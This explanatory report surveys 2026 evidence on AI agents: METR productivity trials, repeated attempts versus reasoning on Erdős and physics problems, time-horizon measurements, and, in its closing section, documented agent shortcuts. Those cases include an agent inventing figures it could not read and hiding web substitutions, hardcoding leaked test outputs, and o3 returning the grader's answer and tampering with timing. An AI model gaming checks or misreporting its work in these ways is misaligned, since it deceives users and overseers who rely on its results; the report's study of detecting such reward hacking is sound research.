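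A randomised trial gives stronger evidence because chance decides when people use AI. In METR's 2025 trial, 16 experienced developers chose 246 tasks from open-source software projects, and a random draw decided whether they could use AI for each one. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39% (METR, 2026).

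The developers also knew their projects well. Familiarity with the code can make a person several times faster, so an AI tool has less to add. The 19% slowdown therefore applies to experts using early-2025 tools on familiar code, and METR now thinks developers have since become faster with AI.

### Why the follow-up trial was hard to interpret

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who had taken part in the first trial, tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more). For the 47 newcomers, tasks took an estimated 4% less time (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so neither result clearly shows a speed-up.

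The bigger problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) called the new data an unreliable guide to AI's current effect. Some developers refused to take part. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. The trial therefore missed many tasks where AI would have helped most, and probably underestimated the speed-up.

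Other problems affected the measurements. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged more developers from taking part. Some developers worked on something else while an agent was running, so they struggled to say how long each task had taken. Some also produced work of different quality with and without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks they were assigned to do without AI.

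METR's overall estimate from the second trial was a speed-up of about 6%. A separate analysis of the same data, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), found speed-ups of 5% to 25% depending on the tasks and developers, and 20% overall after adjusting for these differences. The 20% figure is based on values chosen to favour high speed-ups, to see how much the missing tasks and developers might matter, so it is not a best guess.

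METR has since considered shorter trials, higher pay and giving everyone the same task. Its November 2026 pilot used a fixed task, so people couldn't hold back tasks they would rather do with AI. But everyone in the pilot had AI, so the 1.8-fold speed-up METR found with Fable 5 measures the benefit of a newer model rather than the benefit of using AI at all.

### How fast people feel

Developers in the first trial also overestimated the time AI saved them, by 40 percentage points on average. They believed it had saved them about a fifth of their time when it had slowed them down. METR (2025) considered this overestimate a more robust finding than the slowdown, which it suspected might not hold more generally.

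That is a reason to be cautious about later surveys. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers about their use of AI between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the median answer was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording.

A large speedup doesn't always bring an equally large gain in value, because AI changes which tasks people choose to do. A researcher might use AI to spend an hour building an interactive dashboard that would have taken a week by hand. Without AI, the researcher might never have thought the dashboard worth building.

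Some of the answers were probably too high. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. METR could examine public work from two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. The sample also may not be typical, since only about 2% of people invited by email responded.

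Records of finished work don't rely on memory, but they don't show how long the work would have taken without AI. Epoch AI had language models estimate this for code by 41 main contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. By these estimates, on 8% of their working days in the second quarter of 2026, the contributors produced code that would have taken more than 24 hours without AI, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch AI treats the estimates as an upper limit on time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built it differently.

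### From more code to more software

Checking can also limit what a whole company gains. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses records from 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026 to compare early adopters of AI coding tools with firms that adopted them later or not at all. After adopting agents, firms produced 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more code changes for review.

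Chen and Stratton found a small increase in the number of tasks that teams completed and put into use, but it could have been due to chance. Their estimates rule out an increase of more than 12%. They also checked whether the tasks had become larger, which would have hidden a gain, and found no evidence of this.

Code review seems to explain much of the difference. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and involved more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes for revision. Agents made code quicker to write, but people still had to check it before the firm could use it. The figures are averages for whole firms, including engineers who may have used the tools little or not at all, so they probably understate the effect on heavy users.

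## Do agents do well by reasoning better, or by working fast and trying often?

An agent that works quickly and cheaply can try a task 20 times while a person tries it once, which alone could put it ahead even if each of its attempts is worse than the person's. An agent may also reason better, meaning that it more often works out which steps lead to a solution. In 2026 results from mathematics and physics, the strongest agents solved very hard problems in a single attempt, so speed and repetition can't be the whole explanation. But a single attempt can last for days and include a lot of trial and error, which makes it harder to tell how much comes from better reasoning and how much from speed and repetition.

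If agents do well because they are fast and try often, their lead should shrink when people get more time or when agents get only one attempt. If agents do well because they reason better, they should solve some problems that people fail to solve no matter how much time they have.

### What repeated attempts can do

Suppose an agent succeeds on each attempt with probability p, and the result of one attempt has no bearing on the next. All k attempts then fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one succeeds is:

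1 − (1 − p)^k

An agent that succeeds one time in ten (p = 0.1) has an 88% chance of at least one success in 20 attempts.

| Chance per attempt | 5 attempts | 20 attempts | 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 18% | 39% |
| 10% | 41% | 88% | Over 99% |
| 50% | 97% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

A right answer somewhere among 20 attempts is useful only if a grader can pick it out. Suppose the grader accepts every right answer but also accepts wrong answers at a rate f. The share of accepted answers that are right is:

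p / (p + (1 − p) × f)

With p = 0.1 and f = 0.05, 69% of the answers that the grader accepts are right. Twenty attempts produce, on average, two right answers and about 0.9 wrong answers that the grader accepts. More attempts don't raise the 69%, because the formula doesn't include k, the number of attempts. On a harder problem, where p is 0.01, the same grader's share falls to 17%.

Google DeepMind used an AI system to look for solutions to open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to *LeanMarathon* (2026), only 6.5% of 200 candidate solutions, or 13, were "meaningfully correct". Even that figure may overstate what the system proved, because *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out that the successes included solutions the system had found in the existing literature.

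Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, avoids most of this difficulty. Its checker accepts a proof only if every step follows, so f is close to zero as long as someone has stated the problem correctly. Mathematics is therefore unusually well suited to repeated attempts.

Repeated attempts also help less than the first formula suggests, because an agent often fails for the same reason each time. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two runs of GPT-5 Pro, a 2025 model, on 48 very hard mathematics problems. The model solved six in each run. If it had been equally likely to solve every problem in each run, it should have solved about 11 different problems across the two. It solved eight, because four were the same in both runs. Newer models solve nearly all of these problems.

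### Giving people more time

The clearest test of extra time used RE-Bench (2024), METR's set of machine-learning research problems. The results are now dated, since the agents ran models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview. When people and agents both had two hours, the best agents scored about four times as high as the human experts. With eight hours, people scored slightly higher. With 32 hours in total, divided among several attempts, people scored about twice as high as the best agent.

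The agents made quick gains and then improved little, while people used the extra hours well, as the speed explanation predicts. People probably spent much of a two-hour session reading the problem and getting the code to run, so the agents' early lead is weak evidence of who understood the research better.

Longer contests no longer favour people so clearly. The Decoder reported that an OpenAI model came second at the 2025 world finals of AtCoder's heuristics contest, after writing code for nearly ten hours without stopping. Problems in these contests usually have no known best answer, so contestants keep improving their scores until time runs out. The tasks were different from RE-Bench's, so we can't tell from this result exactly how far the crossover has moved.

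Scientific American reported that an experimental OpenAI model attempted the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems under the same time limits as the students, in two 4.5-hour sessions, without tools or the internet. It solved five of the six problems, and only 26 of the 630 students scored higher. But equal time doesn't remove a speed advantage, because a model can write and discard far more text in 4.5 hours than a student can.

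No experiment on the models of late 2026 seems to be as clean as RE-Bench. The best recent evidence comes from tests that allow agents only one attempt, and from problems that people have already worked on for decades.

### Giving agents one attempt

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 50 unpublished theoretical physics problems, supplied by specialists, with answers that are easy to check but hard to guess. A world expert would need about a day or less to solve a typical one. Five agents had one attempt at each problem, without hints. GPT-6 Astra, with access to web search, got 49 right at an average cost of $2.33. Claude Opus 5.5 got 46 right, and the weakest agent, running GLM 5.3, got 21.

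One problem requires a calculation about black holes similar to one in a published paper. The paper's setting has five dimensions and the problem's has four, so the solver has to adapt the equations and then solve them numerically. One of the paper's authors needed about a day. Two of the weaker agents found the paper but used its five-dimensional formulas unchanged, while Astra got the right answer.

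Astra also wrote the fewest tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write), about 0.9 million over the 50 problems. The agent running DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash wrote 23 million and got 27 problems right. Astra got the best results with much less searching, so the amount of trial and error didn't decide which agent did better. This comparison is between agents, so it doesn't measure Astra's reasoning against a person's.

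Chandra and colleagues found subtle errors in some of the human experts' solutions when they consulted the experts about several more problems they at first thought Astra had failed. Astra's answers matched the corrected solutions.

The test can't show whether agents can solve problems that people can't, because the experts had already solved every problem in it. The researchers call these "turn-the-crank" problems, which extend an earlier result using known techniques. They also advised contributors to publish important results rather than submit them for the test. Each agent ran only once, so its score might differ slightly on another run.

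First Proof is a similar exercise in mathematics, with problems that researchers have solved but not yet published. In its second round, in June 2026, the best model got six or seven of the ten problems right, according to *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026). *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) reports that, between them, the four AI systems earned a passing grade on seven. Pooling the four systems' attempts therefore added at most one problem to the best model's score.

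### Problems that people had not solved

Adamczewski and Bloom tested agents on problems that nobody had solved. Bloom, who runs a website that collects Erdős's problems, picked the 68 conjectures that seemed hardest and most interesting. Mathematicians had worked on most of them for decades. Each agent had one attempt to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, with up to $300 and 72 hours per attempt.

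A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two. The other four agents, which ran two older OpenAI models and two versions of Claude Fable, solved none. All five used the same scaffold and were fast and cheap by human standards, so speed alone doesn't explain Astra's success. Astra had a larger budget than the others because of a pricing mix-up, but the researchers didn't count a third solution that cost more than $300.

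They then reran Astra on many of the problems with varying budgets and settings. The results, which include the first run, show where repetition helps.

| Problem | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| #74 | 6 of 6 |
| #126 | 4 of 4 |
| #1 | 2 of 4 |
| #548 | 1 of 3 |
| #571 | 1 of 3 |
| 56 other problems | 0 of 172 |

Of these 192 attempts, 14 (7%) succeeded. If every attempt had the same 7% chance, six successes out of six on one problem would happen about once in seven million, so the problems clearly differed in how hard they were for Astra. It needed only one attempt at #74 and #126, but repetition mattered for the three problems it solved only sometimes.

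Two to five attempts at each of the other 56 problems solved none of them. If each attempt had even a 1% chance of success, 172 attempts would include at least one success 82% of the time. Many more attempts might still solve some of these problems, but the cost would rise quickly. The first run cost about $20,000 and solved two problems, while all the attempts together cost more than $220,000 and solved five.

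Problem #1 fits the reasoning explanation well, because extra time had not helped people solve it. It dates from 1931 and concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two selections have the same sum, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. Erdős thought that such a set could never be packed much more tightly than the powers of two. Astra proved that it can be packed more tightly by any factor, if the set is large enough. Its two successful attempts took 27 and 84 hours, so it was still making useful progress long after the agents in RE-Bench had fallen behind people.

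People and other AI systems soon solved more of these problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a web page that tracks the problems, listed a total of 17 of the 68 as solved by 29 October.

### Counterexamples and proofs

The same thing happened across mathematics. In August 2026, *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) looked at five older lists of famous open problems and found three problems that people had solved with AI that year. By December, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) had ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been solved in the previous six months, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025 combined. They include the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved in November with the company's internal models.

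Many of these results could still have come from fast searching if they were mostly counterexamples. A counterexample is a single case that disproves a general claim, and a computer can sometimes find one by generating many candidates and testing each. A proof has to cover every case, including infinitely many that nobody can test.

Among the top 300 problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. These counts don't support an earlier suspicion that AI was better at counterexamples. The mathematician Timothy Gowers saw some reason to suspect this in August, observing in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (2026) that AI had used counterexamples to solve nearly all of the most famous problems it had solved by then.

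Gowers pointed out that the category is also less clear than it looks. Astra's solution to problem #74 is technically a disproof. The problem is about colouring the points of a network so that no two connected points share a colour. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that a network could come extremely close to needing only two colours and still need infinitely many. To refute this, Astra had to show that three colours are enough for every network that comes close enough to needing two, which could not be established by testing individual networks.

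### How many attempts lay behind the announcements

The mathematician Terence Tao criticized AI companies in a 2026 lecture, which Adamczewski and Bloom discuss, for usually announcing the problems their models solve and not the ones they fail. He added that companies often leave out the number of attempts, the cost and the help people gave.

In August 2026, OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a selection of ten results from an early version of Astra, each on a long-standing problem. OpenAI put the cost at less than $2,000 per result, but Willison (2026) noted that it had not said how many other problems it had spent that much on without success. Without that number, readers can't tell whether the ten results came from trying 20 problems or 2,000.

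OpenAI gave more detail about a much larger release in October. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model produced results on 372 of about 4,000 open problems, or 9%. OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as full solutions, or about 6% of the problems it tried. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples, close to djbinder's figure.

The average result took about three hours of the computing power that ChatGPT Pro uses, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate cost $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, OpenAI spent about $1,100 to $11,000 per result. Almost all of the results came from one agent and one prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026).

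So OpenAI seems to have gained more from trying many problems than from trying each one many times. A mathematician who spent just three hours on each of 4,000 problems would need about six years of full-time work. This scale helps explain why there were hundreds of results at once, but not how a single agent solved any one of them in a few hours.

Some results probably took much more effort. OpenAI said that one of them, a major step towards the Riemann hypothesis, did not come from its standard procedure. Leech and colleagues take this to mean that it used far more computing power. OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the results, so outsiders can't tell how much guidance the rest involved.

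Choosing the right problem can matter too. After OpenAI's August announcement, other people gave older models one of the same problems, about algebraic objects called nonsofic groups. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable both solved it in an ordinary chat window, according to a comment in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* (thezvi). Perhaps these models could have solved it earlier if someone had asked, but the people asking now knew that a solution existed and which way the answer went, so they had a better idea of what to ask for.

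### Why the explanations are hard to separate

Limiting an agent to one attempt removes only some of the repetition. In the Erdős test, Astra could run programs, hand parts of the work to other agents and check pieces of a proof in Lean as often as its budget allowed. Its 15-hour solution to #74 in the first run counts as one attempt, but it may have included many failed ideas. People also try and reject ideas while they think, so some of this searching would normally count as reasoning.

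Agents also know far more than any one person, an advantage separate from speed and reasoning. When Chandra and colleagues took away web search, Astra still got 46 of the 50 physics problems right, although many depend on detailed formulas from research papers. They concluded that the models had memorised large parts of the literature. A physicist would have to look up the formulas, and few physicists could attempt more than a fraction of the problems.

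Some of the new mathematics also seems to draw on this knowledge. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer recognised one of his favourite techniques in OpenAI's solutions to two problems he considered as different as could be. He called the solutions "deeply creative". An agent that knows thousands of techniques has more chances to find one that fits, but it still has to see that a technique from one field applies in another, which mathematicians usually count as insight when one of them does it.

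Training makes the two explanations even harder to separate, because reinforcement learning itself relies on many attempts. Fast, cheap attempts during training can teach a model to solve a new problem in one attempt. An OpenAI researcher told The Decoder that the same reinforcement learning system had helped train the olympiad model, the AtCoder model and ChatGPT Agent. Training can make models more persistent in the same way. In a post that Clark discusses, OpenAI described a newer model that could keep working towards a goal through repeated attempts over a long period.

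Even so, speed can't explain why agents have improved so much. Models were already fast in 2024, when people overtook them within eight hours on RE-Bench. Leading models from mid-2025 were also fast, but according to Clark they would have scored only about 30% on MirrorCode, the program-rebuilding test, and could manage only simpler programs such as a calendar tool. A year later, Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree and the even larger pkl, a configuration language developed by Apple. The biggest change is that each attempt is more likely to succeed, which matters a lot when agents can try many times. Twenty attempts at a 1% chance each give an 18% chance of at least one success, while twenty at 10% each give 88%. Better reasoning and wider knowledge improve the chance of success on each attempt, and speed allows enough attempts to turn a modest chance into a high one, provided that a reliable grader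 can recognise the solution.

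## Do agents fall behind people when results are hard to check?

Agents currently do worse than people on hard-to-check work that depends on judgement, such as choosing what to measure or deciding whether an argument holds up. When a program can mark the result, the best agents can finish software tasks that take a person about a week. It is less clear whether the gap in judgement will last. Agents' judgement may be lagging behind their checkable skills, in which case it should improve as those skills have. Or agents may lack something that their current training doesn't supply, in which case the gap will stay open or widen.

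### Tasks as long as a working week

By early 2026, METR's 228 tasks had become too easy for the best models. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, whose 50% time horizon (the length of task it completes half the time) was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The set had few very long tasks, and the human completion times for these were more often guesses. METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

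In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues published results from an enlarged set of tasks. METR added tasks that it estimated would take people far longer, along with more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Timing people on such long tasks is expensive. Tasks in the older set usually had four attempts each. At that rate, a 40-hour task would need 160 hours of paid work, and some attempts would probably fail. Estimates are cheaper but leave more room for error.

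Faisal reports from The Information, a news site, that models including GPT-6 Astra can now finish week-long tasks and that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows tenfold each year, compared with eightfold under METR's earlier estimate of a four-month doubling time. In January, Cotra expected the best time horizon at the end of 2026 to be about 24 hours, with only a 20% chance of it exceeding about 40 hours.

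Progress on checkable tasks has not slowed. When METR reviewed Claude Mythos 5.2 in September, it saw a substantial improvement over Fable 5.1 on these tasks. Much of the evidence came from a restricted version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. But METR (2026) thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research and development.

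### Designing tests and scoring arguments

METR's November update also included tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored the designs. The researchers did not consider any of them useful, but they rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar", Newsroom America reports.

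These two results can both be true if a design can meet the bar without being useful. A design might have clear instructions and a sensible scoring method but measure something METR already knows. Faisal describes the outcome more harshly, saying that no model met the bar on judgement-heavy work.

How much we can conclude from "none useful" depends on how many designs the staff scored and how often they would find a person's design useful. If they would find one in ten of a competent researcher's designs useful, an equally good model would still have a 35% chance of producing no useful designs in a set of ten, but only about a 0.5% chance in a set of 50. The result would be easier to interpret alongside results from a group of people designing evaluations under the same conditions.

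The improvement over the year suggests that the lag is closing, but it is only a change between two verbal ratings, so it can't be used to calculate a doubling time. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish.

Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR (2026) had tested a similar skill in September, when it had ten business days to examine Opus 5.5. One of its five tasks, Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, draws on a collection of rated conceptual arguments. Philosophical arguments have no answer key, so people's ratings have to serve as the standard. A model may score badly because it missed a flaw, or because it disagreed with the raters about how much the flaw matters. A low score is therefore weaker evidence of poor judgement than a failed calculation would be of poor arithmetic.

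An earlier METR review gives a more concrete example of poor judgement. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model METR had evaluated could solve. But on a separate, more open-ended research task, it chose poorly which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. This suggests a real gap in judgement, at least in June, although one open-ended task can't show how large it was.

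### Real work at OpenAI and Google

Companies can also test agents on the tasks their employees give them. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examined how coding agents were speeding up the company's research and where they remained uneven. The models did worse on employees' tasks than on METR's original tasks, which were easier to do and to check.

In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. By comparison, an agent with a 40-hour horizon and a slope of 1 on METR's curve would pass about 93% of three-hour tasks. Rounding or a few unlucky runs can't explain a difference this large.

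But agents didn't always do worse on work that called for judgement. They succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved checking training runs, which often means deciding whether something looks wrong. They failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the process of running a trained model to produce answers. Code is usually easier to test than an opinion about a training run, so if agents were simply worse at judgement, they should have done better on the coding tasks. The size and difficulty of the software may matter more than how easily someone can check it.

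OpenAI's researchers nevertheless use agents heavily, and the biggest users run up bills of up to $23,000 a day. A September post with the same main title, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". OpenAI defined this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities and decided which results to pursue.

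*Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety and security report from Google, similarly found no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's own AI research and development. Agents were automating some parts of the process, but people remained involved.

### Are benchmarks 33 times too generous?

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam argues that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what agents can do in real work. For an 80% success rate, he puts benchmark-based horizons at 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's.

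The benchmark side of this comparison is an estimate. Naam converts scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks, into METR-style time horizons. He uses the ECI scores of the models that the companies tested to get the figures of 33 and 41. He also calculates a horizon of 26.7 hours for the most capable models on 1 September, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's.

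Dividing 26.7 hours by 133 and 177 gives company horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. The other hours in the table follow from these horizons, assuming Naam used the same company figures throughout. The last row uses *AI 2027*, an influential forecast of rapid AI progress.

| 80% horizon | OpenAI comparison | Google comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Company's own tasks | About 12 minutes | About 9 minutes |
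| Benchmark-based, same models | 6.6 hours (33 times) | 6.2 hours (41 times) |
| Benchmark-based, leading models | 26.7 hours (133 times) | 26.7 hours (177 times) |
| *AI 2027* scenario | 22 hours (111 times) | 17 hours (114 times) |

METR's own results provide a rough check. If 50% horizons are still four to six times as long as 80% horizons, as in Kwa and colleagues' data, an 80% horizon of 6.6 hours corresponds to a 50% horizon of 26 to 40 hours, close to the working week in METR's update. By the same ratio, an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours would correspond to a 50% horizon of 107 to 160 hours, or about three to four working weeks. The figures of 33 and 41 therefore look plausible as comparisons with the benchmark, but 133 and 177 are probably too high.

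Using an 80% success rate also makes the gap look larger than a 50% rate would. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks. If that result and the 12-minute horizon describe the same agents and kinds of task, METR's formula gives a 50% horizon of a little over two hours. The benchmark-based 50% horizon would still be about 12 to 18 times as long, compared with 33 times at 80%. Agents therefore seem to be further behind in reliability than in the length of task they can sometimes finish.

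Estimates at 80% are also less reliable. METR fits only two numbers to each model's results, so the 80% horizon is not fully independent of the 50% one. METR explains that a model's 80% horizon can fall when the model improves on very hard tasks, because the fitted curve becomes flatter. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* argues that METR's 80% horizons are off by an order of magnitude.

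### Replies to Naam

Naam's essay addresses three replies from critics, one of which is that ECI might not be the best measure. The check against METR's results supports this criticism for the 26.7-hour figure, but weakens the 33 and 41 figures much less.

Another reply is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. METR examined internal Anthropic data and found that AI was speeding up the company's progress, but Anthropic had the most informative evidence redacted. Naam argues that Anthropic should publish data as detailed as OpenAI's. Until it does, outsiders can't tell whether the company's agents do better on employees' tasks.

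The third reply concerns impossible tasks. An employee may ask for something nobody could do, perhaps because a file is missing or the idea doesn't work. Even a small share of such tasks can greatly shorten an agent's 80% horizon. The agent in the earlier worked example has a 50% horizon of two hours and an 80% horizon of 30 minutes. If 15% of its tasks are impossible, it has to pass 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Its 80% horizon then falls to 7.5 minutes, while its 50% horizon falls only to 84 minutes.

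That could explain a good part of the reliability gap without any weakness in the agent's judgement, depending on how many of the companies' tasks really were impossible. People would fail the impossible ones too, so the fairest test would be to measure how often employees finish the same tasks.

Naam's evidence on growth is harder to answer. He finds that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicts. If agents' performance on company tasks had followed that trend, a 33-fold difference would mean a delay of about five doublings, or 18 months. His evidence suggests that the gap is widening, so a lasting problem is more likely than a lag that is closing.

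Four months is a short period, though, and the tasks may have changed during it. OpenAI noted in September that agents were handling increasingly complex work. If employees give better agents harder tasks of the same length, the measured horizon can stay the same while the agents improve. Testing each new model on the same set of real tasks would avoid this problem.

### Why agents do worse on real work

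Reinforcement learning depends on scores, which come much faster for tasks that are easy to check. An automatic test that takes one minute can score 1,440 attempts a day, one after another. A new research direction may take months to prove worthwhile, and by then it can be hard to tell which decision made the difference. If this explanation is right, the gap should last wherever good scores remain slow or expensive to get, and narrow first where people find faster ways to score judgement.

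Real work also depends on things that nobody writes down. An employee knows what the team tried last month, which results a manager distrusts and how carefully a particular piece of code needs testing. METR's self-contained tasks avoid this problem, but METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their scores drop substantially when someone judges the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests. If missing context is the main cause, agents should catch up as companies give them better access to records and past discussions, although some knowledge may be hard to record.

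METR times contractors who are new to the work, so it thinks its human times are probably longer than an experienced professional would need. A task that counts as ten hours in the benchmark might take only one or two hours for an employee who knows the project.

If OpenAI measured its tasks in employees' hours, adjusting for the 5- to 18-fold gap between outside contractors and maintainers described earlier would cut Naam's 33 to between 2 and 7. The real correction is probably smaller, because METR designs its tasks to need little background knowledge, but it could still account for much of the difference between the benchmark and the companies. To that extent, they are measuring the same ability in different kinds of hours, and the difference can be explained without a lasting gap or a lag.

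### How reliable are time horizons?

Recent reanalyses support METR's overall trend more than its exact figures. In November, ErnestScribbler examined how uncertainty in the human times affects the results, and doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But if METR's human times are all too high or too low by the typical difference in speed between people, horizons shift by a factor of 2.3. A horizon estimated at 40 hours could then be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours.

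This kind of error affects old and new models alike, so it barely changes the doubling time. It is also much too small to explain a 33-fold gap by itself. ErnestScribbler identifies one possible bias that could change the trend. If METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, the human times on those tasks would be too short compared with the rest. Nobody can check this unless METR releases more data.

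Nguyen and Fithian questioned a different assumption, that a task's difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes people. They estimated each task's difficulty from the successes and failures of 26 models and compared it with the human time. Difficulty was nearly flat for tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes, and rose roughly in a straight line for shorter and longer tasks. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

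This mostly affects how we interpret progress by older models. For example, GPT-4 had a horizon of about four minutes, and a model with a 15-minute horizon may have been only slightly better. It also affects Naam's comparison, because the companies' 9- and 12-minute horizons fall inside the flat range. If difficulty follows the same pattern in employees' tasks, an agent with a 12-minute horizon may be hardly weaker than one with a 30-minute horizon. Using 30 minutes instead of 12 would reduce the OpenAI ratio from 33 to about 13.

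Nguyen and Fithian's method predicted results on unseen tasks better than METR's did. They did not dispute that horizons had grown exponentially, but they warned against assuming that the straight line continues beyond the longest tasks in their data, which take about 30 hours. METR's newest horizons are in that range.

Small choices in the analysis also matter more as models approach the limits of the task set. When METR corrected a modelling mistake in early 2026, recent models' 50% horizons fell by up to 20%, while older models' horizons changed less. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fitted four different trends to the older data, and all four matched it about equally well. Their forecasts differed widely, so a 3.6-month doubling time is a poor guide to how long the gap on real work will last.

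People also become less reliable as tasks get longer, which a fixed standard of 50% or 80% reliability ignores. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* looks for the longest task on which a model is at least as reliable as METR's human contractors. This horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. The result suggests that models are catching up with people in reliability, but only on checkable tasks. It also depends on the contractors' failures, some of which may be due to how METR paid them.

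How long a task takes people may be the wrong measure of its difficulty for agents when the task requires judgement. Nguyen and Fithian cite earlier studies in which human time was a poor predictor of AI success, one on understanding videos and another on a broad range of economically useful tasks. A person can spend an hour writing a routine report or choosing a research question, but an agent's chance of doing well could be very different for the two tasks.

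## What kinds of shortcuts do agents take?

The documented shortcuts fall into six kinds: agents have invented or swapped their inputs, fitted their results to the visible tests, changed the measurement, looked up the answer, done an easier task while reporting the full one, and met a goal in a way that harmed someone else. A single run can combine several. Most cases come from programming and security tests, where researchers keep full records and search them for cheating, so they can't show how common each kind is in other work.

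### Inventing or swapping the inputs

In the bill-copying task from the 2025 study by Wang and colleagues, the agent that couldn't read the scanned bills made up plausible numbers and delivered an Excel file that looked complete. It never mentioned in its written reasoning that it had made up the numbers. The researchers found the problem by examining what the agent had done at each step.

In another task, an agent had to write a report using 10-Ks, the annual reports that US companies file with the financial regulator, which the user had supplied as PDFs. The agent had trouble extracting the numbers from the PDFs, so it searched the web for 10-Ks instead. These reports are public, so the web copies may have contained the same figures. But the agent could also have picked up the wrong year's report, and if the user had supplied private accounts, there would have been no copy online.

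A swap like this can be a reasonable workaround if the agent tells the user about it. But Wang and colleagues concluded that agents mostly used web searches to hide that they couldn't read the user's files. Inventing figures is worse, because a user can at least compare a web copy with the original, but an invented total has no source.

### Fitting the visible tests

Programming tasks often come with tests that the agent can run while it works. Suppose a program should add up any invoice, and the only visible test uses an invoice that totals $240. A program that always answers "$240" passes the test but gives the wrong answer for any invoice with a different total.

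In SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark in which agents repair bugs in existing software, one agent got hold of tests it was not meant to see and wrote the exact error message the tests checked for into its code. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes how the company behind the code editor Cursor found this case by having a model read through agents' trajectories.

Other agents write code that does some real work but is much better suited to the tests than to any other use. *Hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them* reports this on GSO, a set of tasks in which agents have to make existing software faster. Some of the agents' changes passed the tests for both correctness and speed, so the researchers could not identify these shortcuts from the scores alone. They therefore had GPT-5 compare each change with an expert's and judge whether it was a real improvement.

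An agent can fit its solution to the visible tests without changing them, and a fresh set of tests can expose this. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025), a benchmark built to make reward hacking easy, uses hidden tests for this purpose. It checks separately for agents that edit the test files, which changes the measurement.

### Changing the measurement

The best-known examples involve o3, an OpenAI model from 2025. One task in METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* was to write a fast program for a graphics chip. The grader compared the program's output with a correct answer and timed the program. o3 wrote a program that returned the grader's own answer and interfered with the timing, so it seemed correct and almost infinitely fast.

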